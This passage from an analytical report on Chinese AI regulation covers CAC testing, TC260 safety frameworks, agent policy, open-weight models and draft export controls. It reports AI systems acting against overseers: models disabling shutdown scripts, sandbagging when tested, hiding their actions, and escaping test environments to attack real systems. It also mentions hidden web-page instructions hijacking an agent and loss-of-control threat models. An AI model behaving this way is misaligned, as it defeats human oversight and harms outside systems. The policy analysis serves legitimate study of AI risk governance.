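| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Harm to privacy, reputation or health |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate medical information |

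Only eight of the 31 risks fall under core socialist values, and some of those, such as terrorism, would worry any government. But they get disproportionate weight in testing. A company needs at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two categories, which include these eight, and only 20 on each of the others. All the questions that a model must refuse come from the first two categories.

None of the 31 risks is specifically about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. TC260 raised long-term risks elsewhere in the February document. The first draft of the national standard, which would have more force, followed in May 2024 but didn't specify them, as Ng pointed out later that year. A model could in principle pass the tests and still give good advice on growing a dangerous virus, unless an examiner asked about it.

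### Labels, companions and ethics committees

Since September 2025, companies have had to give AI-generated text, images, audio and video one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata label and tell viewers when something is, or seems to be, AI-made. The rule helps against fraud and deepfakes, and makes it easier for officials to trace content to its source.

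The newest binding rules cover AI companions. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes how the CAC and four other agencies changed them between the December 2025 draft and the April 2026 final version. The draft applied to all human-like AI, but the final rules, in force since 15 July, apply only to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exempt tutoring bots and office assistants. When a user seems suicidal, companies must now take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or an emergency contact, whereas the draft required a person to take over the conversation.

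The agencies tightened the rules for children. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and they need a parent's consent for users under 14. They must also provide different modes for different age groups. As with the generative AI rules in 2023, officials dropped demands that companies would have struggled to meet, but this time they also added protections that had little to do with politics.

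A third set of rules applies while researchers are still planning a project. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which must review projects before they begin. A draft had required committees only "where conditions permit". Some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. An organisation can pay a service centre to do either review, but the same centre can't do both for one project.

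An ethics committee could stop a dangerous experiment that the CAC would never hear about. But the committee's members may work for the organisation that wants to run the experiment, and much depends on standards that CAICT and another state institute still plan to write. Concordia expects such details to determine how effective the measures are.

### How loss of control entered the guidance

TC260's safety frameworks are not binding, but they show how official thinking has changed. The committee published the first, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for international cooperation on AI. It contained what The Straits Times calls China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario in an AI safety framework. TC260 couldn't rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and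 seek power, and end up competing with humans for control.

A year later, in version 2.0, TC260 added that a sudden, unexpectedly large jump in intelligence might come first. It also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called this a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website, according to China Daily. In his view, the main aim had changed from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control.

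*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also describes growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. An analyst in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (May 2026) was more cautious, saying that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that the leaders hadn't made up their minds about it.

The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), no longer treats loss of control as entirely a future problem. A box on unexpected behaviour describes models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to stop. It also describes models that detected they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done, and others that broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and attacked real systems outside it. TC260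 cites industry reports and names no company, but the last case closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

TC260 now lists such behaviour among the risks inherent in AI models, together with false output and hidden backdoors. It lists cyberattacks by autonomous agents separately, and says that in severe cases they could be large-scale and come without warning. It still treats AI's possible escape from human control as a longer-term danger.

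In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, with models that learn to optimise and repeatedly improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) over whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. TC260 proposes no test or limit there, but it goes a little further in its principles and calls for research into agreed guidelines on catastrophic AI risks.

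### What "first priority" means

In the same statement of principles, TC260 calls innovation and development in AI the "first priority" (第一要务), which critics can fairly take to mean that safety comes second. But the sentence begins by giving development and safety equal weight, and it also calls the prevention of risk the "starting point and end point" of the work, so a regulator who wanted to delay a launch and a company that objected could both quote it. TC260 also used the formula in 2024, so it isn't a response to this year's worries about falling behind the United States.

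A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a new product under supervision, with some room for mistakes. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 includes sandbox entry criteria for different sectors and conditions for exempting companies from liability. According to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls the wider approach a "dynamic balance", with strict measures where risk is high and lighter ones where it is low.

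That approach needs a way to grade risk. TC260 grades a system by where people use it, how intelligent it is, and how widely people use it. An agent that balances the load on a provincial power grid would get a higher grade and need stronger safeguards than one that books meeting rooms in a single office, even if both were adapted from the same model. OhmyNews describes a scale of five levels, with detailed rules for each industry. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, found that TC260 had already introduced grading principles in version 2.0, although OhmyNews treats the grading as new.

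Grading by use is weak because a model can be dangerous before anyone uses it. An unreleased model in a developer's test environment has no customers and no industry, so two of the three factors are little help in grading it. But TC260's own examples of models breaking out come from tests.

The appendix on agents is the most practical part of the document, judging by OhmyNews' description. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person should approve high-risk actions. When a company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and remove any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to personnel management, from hiring to departure, and most of these measures are indeed ordinary precautions against a careless or dishonest employee. They would limit the damage from a misbehaving agent, but a very capable agent might find ways around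 them.

In version 3.0, TC260 also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews points out that the document covers illegal information that threatens ideological security, and makes respect for national sovereignty a principle of trustworthy AI. Its writer concludes that Americans worry about AI escaping human control, whereas China worries about AI escaping the order of the state and society. This contrast is too simple, since much of version 3.0 is about models escaping human control, but it describes the document's range well.

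### Who would check

The CAC's data and technology support centre was among the organisations that wrote version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, according to 新京报's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Wen told state television that the framework isn't compulsory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Companies that depend on the CAC's approval therefore have good reason to take it into account.

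A researcher at a state institute that helped to write it describes a system in which companies assess themselves, outside organisations verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's support centre, admits that the testing isn't ready. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), he says China urgently needs routine professional tests for poisoned training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of models' safeguards. His account is convincing because he works for the regulator and is describing gaps in its own system.

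### Rules for agents

The CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents in May 2026. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The policy calls on developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour and recover from it. Under the policy, users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final say.

These provisions come from a document whose Chinese title calls it "implementation opinions", and opinions can't normally create penalties. Lawyers writing for Mondaq also treat it as a policy document that shows where regulators are heading. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, instead describes the provisions as rules that "require" developers to act.

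Under existing law, companies can still be liable for what their AI agents do. In one example from the lawyers, a customer service agent that should only look up orders also has permission to issue refunds, and it issues one. If an agent with excessive access leaks personal data or pays the wrong person, the company may face fines or lawsuits under data, contract and consumer protection laws. These laws apply after something has gone wrong, and are better suited to small errors such as a mistaken refund than to catastrophes.

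TC260 has meanwhile begun work towards more exact requirements. In the spring it published a 90-page report that sorts the threats from AI agents into 11 kinds and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Concordia, which belongs to the TC260 working group on AI safety, says the report mostly covers near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. The report also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

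A compulsory national standard would change companies' legal obligations, because they may not lawfully sell products or services that fail one. Work on such a standard for agent safety has begun, and Brian Tse of Concordia says it would be the first in the world. If the drafters adopt the measures on identity and permissions, companies will have to show that they manage their agents properly. Only a requirement to test whether an agent resists being stopped would directly address loss of control.

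The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has become more specific about the dangers of frontier AI. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments, bypass safety limits and attack real systems. Concordia AI reported in September that the CAC had also raised the risks of combining AI with biology, which the government's arms control white paper omitted. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote on 13 September that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure.

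### Why CAICT ranked loss of control low

Not every official body considers the danger urgent. CAICT considers AGI-related loss of control unlikely soon and ranks it medium-to-low in its 2025 AI safety report, published in January 2026. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, four people from CAICT, its industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security wrote the report. Their ranking isn't government policy, but they work close to the people who make that policy.

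*AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT based its priorities partly on how much harm a risk could do and how likely it was. This method is sensible, but a low probability doesn't by itself justify a low rank. If loss of control would do ten thousand times as much harm as a large data leak, it would deserve more attention even if it were a thousand times less likely. Whether work on a distant risk can wait depends on how long the work takes, and nobody yet has a reliable method of controlling AI that is much more capable than people.

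The report also reflects CAICT's outlook as an industrial think tank. In the preface, CAICT describes AI Plus as a "development flywheel" in which innovation and use drive each other, and wants to embed a "safety core" in it. From that perspective, problems that slow adoption now would naturally rank above one that might arise with AGI. For instance, the report includes test results for false output, which appeared in more than 10% of answers from each of the 15 models tested.

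CAICT doesn't appear to have revised the ranking. The tests for deception and loss of control that it added in February belong to a new category, "frontier safety", which also covers self-awareness and dangerous misuse, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT's first benchmark, in April 2024, included similar tests, for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but its update in early 2025 gave results only for false output. The new category therefore matters only if CAICT keeps running the tests and publishes the results.

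The incidents in TC260's latest framework make CAICT's judgement look more doubtful, but they don't refute it. CAICT was ranking a danger from AGI, and the models that broke out of their test environments in 2026 weren't AGI by most definitions. An official could still think AGI is distant and conclude that control problems have arrived early.

### A general AI law

A general law could make some of this guidance binding, but the government seems in no hurry to pass one. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued that "conditions are not ripe" for a unified law and that it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, said that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

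So far the legislature has preferred to amend existing laws. It added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but the clause created no new legal duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Guidelines from the same period on emergency response to AI incidents set up procedures but barely mentioned frontier risks.

Scholars have offered fuller alternatives. Groups at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law each wrote a draft of about 30 pages. In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University published a 13-page "basic law" that leaves the details to later regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants separate laws on risk, innovation and the state's own use of AI.

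The Nanjing scholars would ban AI for terrorism, large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors, among other uses. They would place special duties on AI in hospitals, courts, schools and critical infrastructure, and on systems that could spread content or mobilise people on a large scale. They would also limit how the state itself uses AI, which the binding rules described above don't do. In Concordia's summary of the draft, loss of control is not among the banned or high-risk uses. The draft therefore regulates AI mostly by its use, even though the scholars were free to propose other rules. More expert drafts had appeared by October.

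### Censorship, or a start on severe risks?

One reading is that anquan in practice means protecting the Party. The strongest evidence is that a company can't legally launch a chatbot that fails the political questions, but it can launch one that nobody has tested for deception or for help with a pathogen. The 2024 draft standard, which left out long-term risks, also supports China Media Project's view that political control comes first.

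The other reading is that China has built a system that could later enforce rules on severe risks. Companies already submit their models before launch, provincial offices test them, and the CAC can refuse approval. Officials could add questions about pathogens and malware by changing a standard, without a new law. The companion rules, which took effect about seven months after the draft, show that the CAC can quickly extend its powers to harms that have little to do with politics.

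The published enforcement record doesn't fully fit either reading. In June 2025 the CAC reported that, in the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse, it had taken action against more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and penalised about 3,700 accounts. Its targets included unfiled services, apps that digitally undress people, tools that clone a face or voice without consent, and missing labels. Most governments would want to stop much of this. Platforms also do some of the enforcement. According to CAICT's report, the news app Jinri Toutiao blocked over 930,000 low-quality AI-generated items in 2024.

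These records probably understate political control, because most of it happens before launch, when developers train their models to avoid certain answers. If a model refuses as intended, the police and the CAC have nothing to announce. None of the published actions concerned biological weapons or loss of control. Regulators can hardly punish companies for skipping tests that no rule requires, so this absence reflects the rules more than officials' willingness to enforce them.

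The existing regulatory system would suit some severe risks much better than others. A bank of questions can show whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, but to find out whether an AI agent will disable its own shutdown script, testers have to give it a computer and a task and watch what it does. Wang Zhiwei's remarks suggest that the CAC still lacks routine tests even for simpler faults.

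The check also comes too late for some dangers. If a Chinese developer's unreleased model broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the developer might have broken cybersecurity law, but it wouldn't yet have needed to file the model with the CAC. To prevent such an incident, regulators would need powers over what happens inside the laboratory. China's closest equivalent is its ethics committees, which report first to the organisations that set them up.

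## Does concern about safety change what Beijing decides?

Safety concerns have changed the wording of Chinese AI policy and prompted official warnings and new standards. Decisions in which they made the government give up growth are much harder to find. In each of the three cases below, growth conflicted with some kind of safety or control. Officials nearly always also had an economic or strategic reason for what they did.

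### How researchers reach officials

Safety concerns can reach the Party's leaders most directly through Politburo study sessions, where experts brief them. Zheng Nanning briefed the session on AI in April 2025, three months before he warned in public about AI that improves itself. Xi raised the danger of losing control at another session in January 2026, though he was discussing future technologies in general, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Forum*. Outsiders see only official summaries of these sessions, so they can't tell whether Zheng gave the Politburo the same warning. His influence on Xi can only be inferred from the order of events.

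The leaders also take other things from such sessions. In *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"* (Bishop, 2025), the China analyst Bill Bishop calls the last paragraph of the April summary a good guide to how they see global competition. That paragraph describes AI as an international public good and promises help to developing countries.

Influence on the drafting of regulations is better documented. In a 2023 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Matt Sheehan traced the terms and requirements in China's three main AI regulations back to the academics, officials and journalists who first proposed them. He named CAICT and an institute at Tsinghua among the bodies that contributed to the rules. However, those regulations were mostly about online content.

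Zhou Bowen's role at TC260 is more closely related to severe risks. At the first meeting of his working group, on 31 March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Four days later, TC260 published its priorities for the year, which included agents, safeguards, human-like services and data protection. None was specifically about loss of control or biological weapons. Zhou may have had more effect later, since TC260's September framework describes models that disabled shutdown scripts. But nobody has shown who added that description.

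Advisers such as Xue Lan have access to officials, but their advice is mostly private. Legal scholars work more openly. In the spring of 2026, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a draft AI law that would require developers to monitor for catastrophes caused by loss of control or by chains of failures. No state body commissioned the draft.

### The softened rules of 2023

The clearest case of experts changing a binding text is the CAC's softening of its generative AI rules. The CAC issued a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May, according to DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*. Scholars published objections and held roundtables, and Singer and Sheehan found many of the scholars' suggestions in the final text of 10 July. Baidu also lobbied, and had released a limited version of its chatbot a month before the draft.

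But these scholars wanted looser rules. Zhang Linghan, the law professor, titled her analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a phrase common in Party circles. Economic pressure also favored looser rules. Growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the shock of ChatGPT was still fresh. The growth-minded NDRC was also gaining influence over AI policy.

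Any of these could have made the CAC retreat. The scholars probably had more effect on which clauses it changed than on its decision to change them. The case shows that officials listen to experts who help them do what they already need to do, but it is weak evidence that they would accept slower growth because an expert warned them of a danger.

### OpenClaw

The OpenClaw agent spread quickly in China in early 2026, while the government was promoting agents through its manufacturing programme and annual work report. Officials issued warnings in the same weeks. On 5 February the industry ministry reported through its vulnerability database that some versions of OpenClaw had relatively high security risks. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on a web page could trick the agent into leaking data, and also warned of malicious plugins and of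 agents that misunderstood what their users wanted. A week later the Ministry of State Security warned in a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after OpenClaw's mascot, that the agent could spread misinformation. People forwarded a People's Daily report on the emergency team's warning more than 100,000 times on WeChat.

Researchers mostly offered fixes. Tsinghua and the payments company Ant Group published a security framework, Beijing's safety institute built an auditing tool, and CAICT and two universities reported a flaw and supplied a patch. TC260 drafted a guide that covers the agent from installation to removal. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, used OpenClaw to argue that a good agent should be an "honest risk communicator" as well as a capable tool.

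None of these responses required the government to choose between agents and safety. An official who cared only about adoption would also have warned people about data leaks, because a few serious leaks could discourage companies from using agents. The warnings mostly concerned ordinary cybersecurity, which is these agencies' normal work.

The episode may still have had a lasting effect. Concordia AI expected it to speed up the standards for agents that Chinese committees were already drafting. Then in May, the government released its policy on agents, which lists loss of control as a risk. The timing is consistent with OpenClaw having made officials more worried about agents, but they had planned some of this work before it became popular.

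### Why the state favours open models

Open-weight models are a harder test, because the government would have to give up something it values in order to restrict them.

One benefit of releasing open models is influence abroad. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and that developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme based one of its models on Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that accept such models will also accept the technical standards and norms that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules".

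Open release is also a hedge against American chip controls. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. If a company publishes a model, people elsewhere can run and improve it on their own chips. The United States can stop chip shipments, but Cheung and Wang say it has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

Chinese chipmakers benefit too. Once Huawei's engineers have a popular model's weights, they can adjust their software to run it well without waiting for its developer. As more models run well on Huawei's chips, customers have less reason to want Nvidia's.

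Some Chinese scholars add a national security argument. A bank, ministry or military unit that has a model's weights can run it offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can switch it off. This is a good reason for Chinese users to have the weights, but a developer could give them the weights without publishing them. The argument is therefore just as compatible with a policy of keeping the best models in China.

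Companies have their own reasons for releasing models openly, though not everyone inside them favors it. A product director at Z.ai said that American customers wouldn't trust a Chinese company that kept its models closed. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that, according to technicians at Moonshot, the company's researchers preferred open release while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models.

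### What might worry officials

The main problem with open release is that nobody can undo it. Gu Lingyun, an AI scholar in Beijing, raised this in May 2026 at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang in an interview that few people have enough computing power to do serious damage with the largest models. But he works for a company that benefits from open release, and criminals can rent computing power.

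Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing is more likely to intervene over cyberattacks than over dissidents using chatbots, especially if foreigners blamed a Chinese model for a disaster, as many blamed China for the Covid pandemic. He doubts that Beijing fears the dissidents, because the strongest models need expensive hardware and the police already watch the platforms where dissidents would have to reach people. A laboratory demonstration that a model could help make a pathogen might also alarm leaders, but they could respond by ordering developers to remove dangerous training data or train models to refuse such requests.

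Webster's last point may best explain why the government has waited. Several Chinese experts told him that American companies, being ahead, would probably run into the worst surprises first. With a lag of four to nine months, officials would then have roughly that long to stop the next Chinese release. But the plan only works if the Americans recognise the danger and disclose it, and if the models China has already published aren't dangerous enough to matter.

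Several legal scholars want the government to act sooner. At the court's roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file with a regulator. The most advanced technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security. Huang Li wants a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Liao and Zhang of Tongji University, who don't think open models need urgent regulation, would grade these models by capability and how easily they could spread.

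### Two halves of one speech

Xi addressed both sides of the question at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. His first two points appear below, taken from the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026).

| | On open source | On human control |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the speech | First of four points | Second of four points, and again near the end |
| Xi's words | "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" | "ensure that AI is always under human control"; "forestall loss of control" |
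| What he proposed | More innovation and more use of AI in industry | Laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

The two halves conflict if an open-weight model turns out to be dangerous, and Xi didn't say which should come first. Webster reads the speech as evidence that the government hasn't decided, and points out that Xi has paired development with security since 2014. The words on open source are also a weaker commitment than they seem, because they go back to the national AI plan of 2017, when "open source" meant shared code in general rather than the weights of language models.

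Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when Xi mentioned loss of control specifically in connection with AI. She doesn't conclude that he shares the worries of AI safety researchers, because "controllable" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks. She suggests the change could also reflect China's need to show concern about shared risks if it wants to lead internationally.

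Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 just before the speech and published its weights ten days after. The government evidently didn't think Xi's warning about control applied to K3, or didn't think K3 was dangerous enough to stop.

### The draft export catalogue

The commerce ministry was already privately discussing limits on exports of advanced AI models. On 12 June the US government had blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's strongest models, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). By 7 July the ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials at the meetings also discussed making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. Two of Reuters' sources said any limits might apply only to future models, according to Transpacifica. On 27 July the ministry publicly defended Chinese open models against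 a possible American ban, AI Under Heaven's *MiniMax Just Locked Out the West* reports.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of exports that are banned or need a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, and the others concern biomedicine and solar power. According to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the ministries would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17. The table follows Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

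| Proposed treatment | AI technologies |
|---|---|
| Export ban | AI that writes malicious code, alters it to avoid detection and could attack critical systems; models trained on "core data"; advanced agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work; very accurate tools for checking deepfakes in data that crosses the border |
| Licence | Weights, source code and architecture of leading models; models trained on "important data"; advanced agents; tools that find software flaws; design of AI chips and memory; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips; deepfake detection; voice recognition; translation of Chinese and minority languages |
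| No control | Technology that is already public; use of a model abroad through an app or online service |

"Core data" means data whose leak could do particularly serious harm to political security, the economy or public order. "Important data" is the level below. A model can contain some important data without needing a licence for that reason, if such data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets several other conditions.

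A model counts as leading if it passes any one of three tests:

- **Compute:** its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the same figure. No released Chinese model is known to have reached it, and the largest used about 2×10^25 FLOP, a fifth as much, according to ChinaTalk (2026).
- **Size:** it has at least two trillion parameters. Only four Chinese models since mid-2024 do, but Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion.
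- **Rank:** it is in the world's top ten, when the company exports it, for overall performance, a specialised ability, amount of use, safety, training efficiency or something similar. The draft doesn't say whose ranking counts.

The size test suits Chinese models better than the compute test does, because mixture-of-experts models are large but need relatively little compute to train. But developers can easily avoid it by keeping a model just under two trillion parameters.

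The rank test is odd if the aim is to prevent harm. A model ranked tenth in the world for safety would need a licence, while a more dangerous model under all three limits would not.

The ministry promises "automatic licences" for some licensed technologies, including open-source releases, which would let companies export as soon as they report. Colville found no established procedure for issuing these licences for technology exports. For imported goods, they usually take ten working days. That delay would hardly matter to a developer, but the ministry could make it longer.

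The catalogue is still a draft, but its registration requirement took effect immediately. A company must register with the ministry before it sells or licenses any of the 40 technologies abroad or comes under foreign control. ChinaTalk found no such requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks the ministry wants better data before it decides what to license. The form also covers exports made without a contract, a category that may be meant to include open releases.

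### What it would mean for Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it passes the size test whatever its rank, though it appears to fall short of the compute test. But the draft doesn't cover the model's weights, because Moonshot published them in July. Anything Moonshot has not published, such as its training code, would need a licence.

Moonshot's next large model would be a better test. If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged and none of the bans applies to the model, the outcome would depend on how the model leaves China.

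| What Moonshot does with the new model | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it online | No licence |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs it on its own servers abroad | Probably an automatic licence |
| Gives the weights to a foreign cloud company | Ordinary licence |
| Sells the technology to a foreign buyer | Ordinary licence |

Moonshot could therefore give the weights to everyone more easily than to one foreign company. This restriction makes little sense as protection against misuse, because anyone, including criminals, can use publicly released weights, while a cloud company can monitor its customers. It makes more sense if the government wants Chinese models to spread but doesn't want foreign companies to make private deals for Chinese technology.

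The announcement didn't stop open releases. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro later in October. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system for running models faster. Colville thinks DeepInfer might need a licence under the final rules, because the draft covers technology for speeding up leading models and DeepInfer supports the most-used model on one popular ranking. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, described the controls as "not the end of open weight".

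### After the comments closed

The ministries stopped taking comments on 15 November and had published no final version by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) described the scope as undecided on 1 December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the changes a proposal two days later. Registration continues in the meantime.

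The commerce ministry went on to add controls on other goods. From 29 December, companies will need licences to export certain robots, robot joints and related software, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026). The ministry had already introduced new controls on drones, tunnel-boring machines and dredgers. The AI entries are therefore part of a much wider change in export policy, so worries about AI alone are less likely to explain them.

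### Misuse, leverage or keeping technology at home?

The ministry says the purpose is to prevent misuse. According to Global Times, its spokesperson warned that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use AI to attack critical systems, and said the restrictions would keep AI under human control. The entry on malicious code supports the ministry's explanation. Colville's summary of the banned cyber technology includes AI that can escape a closed test environment or copy itself, which is close to what Chinese safety researchers test for. The biomedical part of the draft would also ban exports of techniques for making microbes more dangerous.

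But concern about misuse can't explain most of the list. Designs for AI chips and software that lets different companies' chips work together don't help anyone build a bomb. The controls also don't restrict what a developer may build or use in China. If a company trained a model that evades human oversight, the catalogue wouldn't apply until the technology went abroad.

The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that China's real aim is leverage, which it would gain by letting foreigners depend on its models while keeping the power to slow or stop the supply. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, columnist Catherine Thorbecke also thinks Beijing is showing that it can stop the supply, but is not doing so now. The timing fits this view, since the ministry's first known meetings came a few weeks after the American restrictions of June.

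Some of the evidence that Beijing wants leverage from the draft is weaker than it looks. The Indian Express notes that the draft leaves online access unrestricted, which keeps foreign users dependent on a Chinese provider, but online access is also the easiest kind to police. And any licensing system gives officials leverage, whether or not that was its purpose. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry denies targeting any country and calls the revision routine, though the new registration system makes "routine" hard to believe.

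The third motive, keeping technology at home, explains the most entries, including the chip designs, the large clusters and the solar equipment. It also explains why a company must register when it comes under foreign control, a rule that would have applied to Meta's purchase of Manus. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say the list should prevent "the outflow of core technologies". Open release can still fit this motive, because a company that publishes a model's weights can keep secret the data and training methods a rival would need to build the next model.

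The three motives can coexist, and an official might not separate them. Xi said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security. But in his July speech he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Three months later, his government cited national security as a reason to control the design of memory chips and the translation of minority languages.

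Safety researchers' influence on the catalogue mostly has to be inferred. The catalogue resembles Chen Bing's proposal in that it leaves some technology free, requires licences for some and bans some. But it already distinguished banned from restricted technology long before Chen spoke, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. There is even less sign of Huang Li's idea, because none of the AI entries covers models that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The published accounts of the ministry's July meetings name companies but no safety researchers.

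The final text could provide better evidence. Chen wanted a security assessment before developers publish their most advanced technology, but the draft only calls for reporting. If the ministry makes an automatic licence depend on tests for cyber or biological misuse, developers will have to delay some open releases for safety reasons, even though this will hurt the adoption abroad that the government wants.

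## Would China accept international limits on AI?

China would probably accept narrow limits that bind the United States equally, such as keeping humans in charge of major military decisions. It has shown much less willingness to let foreigners check what its developers are training. By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had published no limit on what either country may build.

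### The UN and a new organisation in Shanghai

Chinese officials want the United Nations to lead on AI. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025, supported a UN scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel now has 40 experts, and the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu et al., 2026), a Fudan University report.

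Several of the plan's 13 proposals would help with severe risks. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) lists shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, a global system for sharing information about threats, and safety guidelines for open-source developers. But the plan came out under the conference's name, not the central government's, and no agency is publicly responsible for carrying it out.

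Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the same conference. A year later China launched it in Shanghai as the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with 29 founding members, including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Senegal, South Africa and Russia. Chatham House describes all 29 as countries of the Global South, although Russia is not usually counted as one. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly.

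WAICO appears to have little power. When Li proposed it, state media listed three goals: cooperation on innovation, help for countries that lack AI, and coordinated governance. Only the third could include severe risks, and the announcement didn't mention any. Chatham House's account of the launch mentions no budget and no power to inspect members or bind them. China's most concrete offer at the time was about 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, through centres it runs with regional groups such as the African Union.

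Apart from China, none of the members Chatham House names has a leading frontier developer. A WAICO limit on frontier models would therefore cover China's companies but not America's. The organisation seems better suited to spreading Chinese models and standards, which Chatham House considers its purpose. Xi similarly proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform at this year's BRICS summit in New Delhi, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

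Yao Xu and his colleagues want governments to draw clear red lines on security. They argue that Western countries are the ones losing interest, because recent summits in Paris and India moved away from safety, and Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes. Their argument is partly fair, but the West's loss of interest also means that China gives up very little by supporting the UN for now. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. As long as the United States blocks strong UN rules, nobody can test whether China would obey them.

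### From Geneva to Shenzhen

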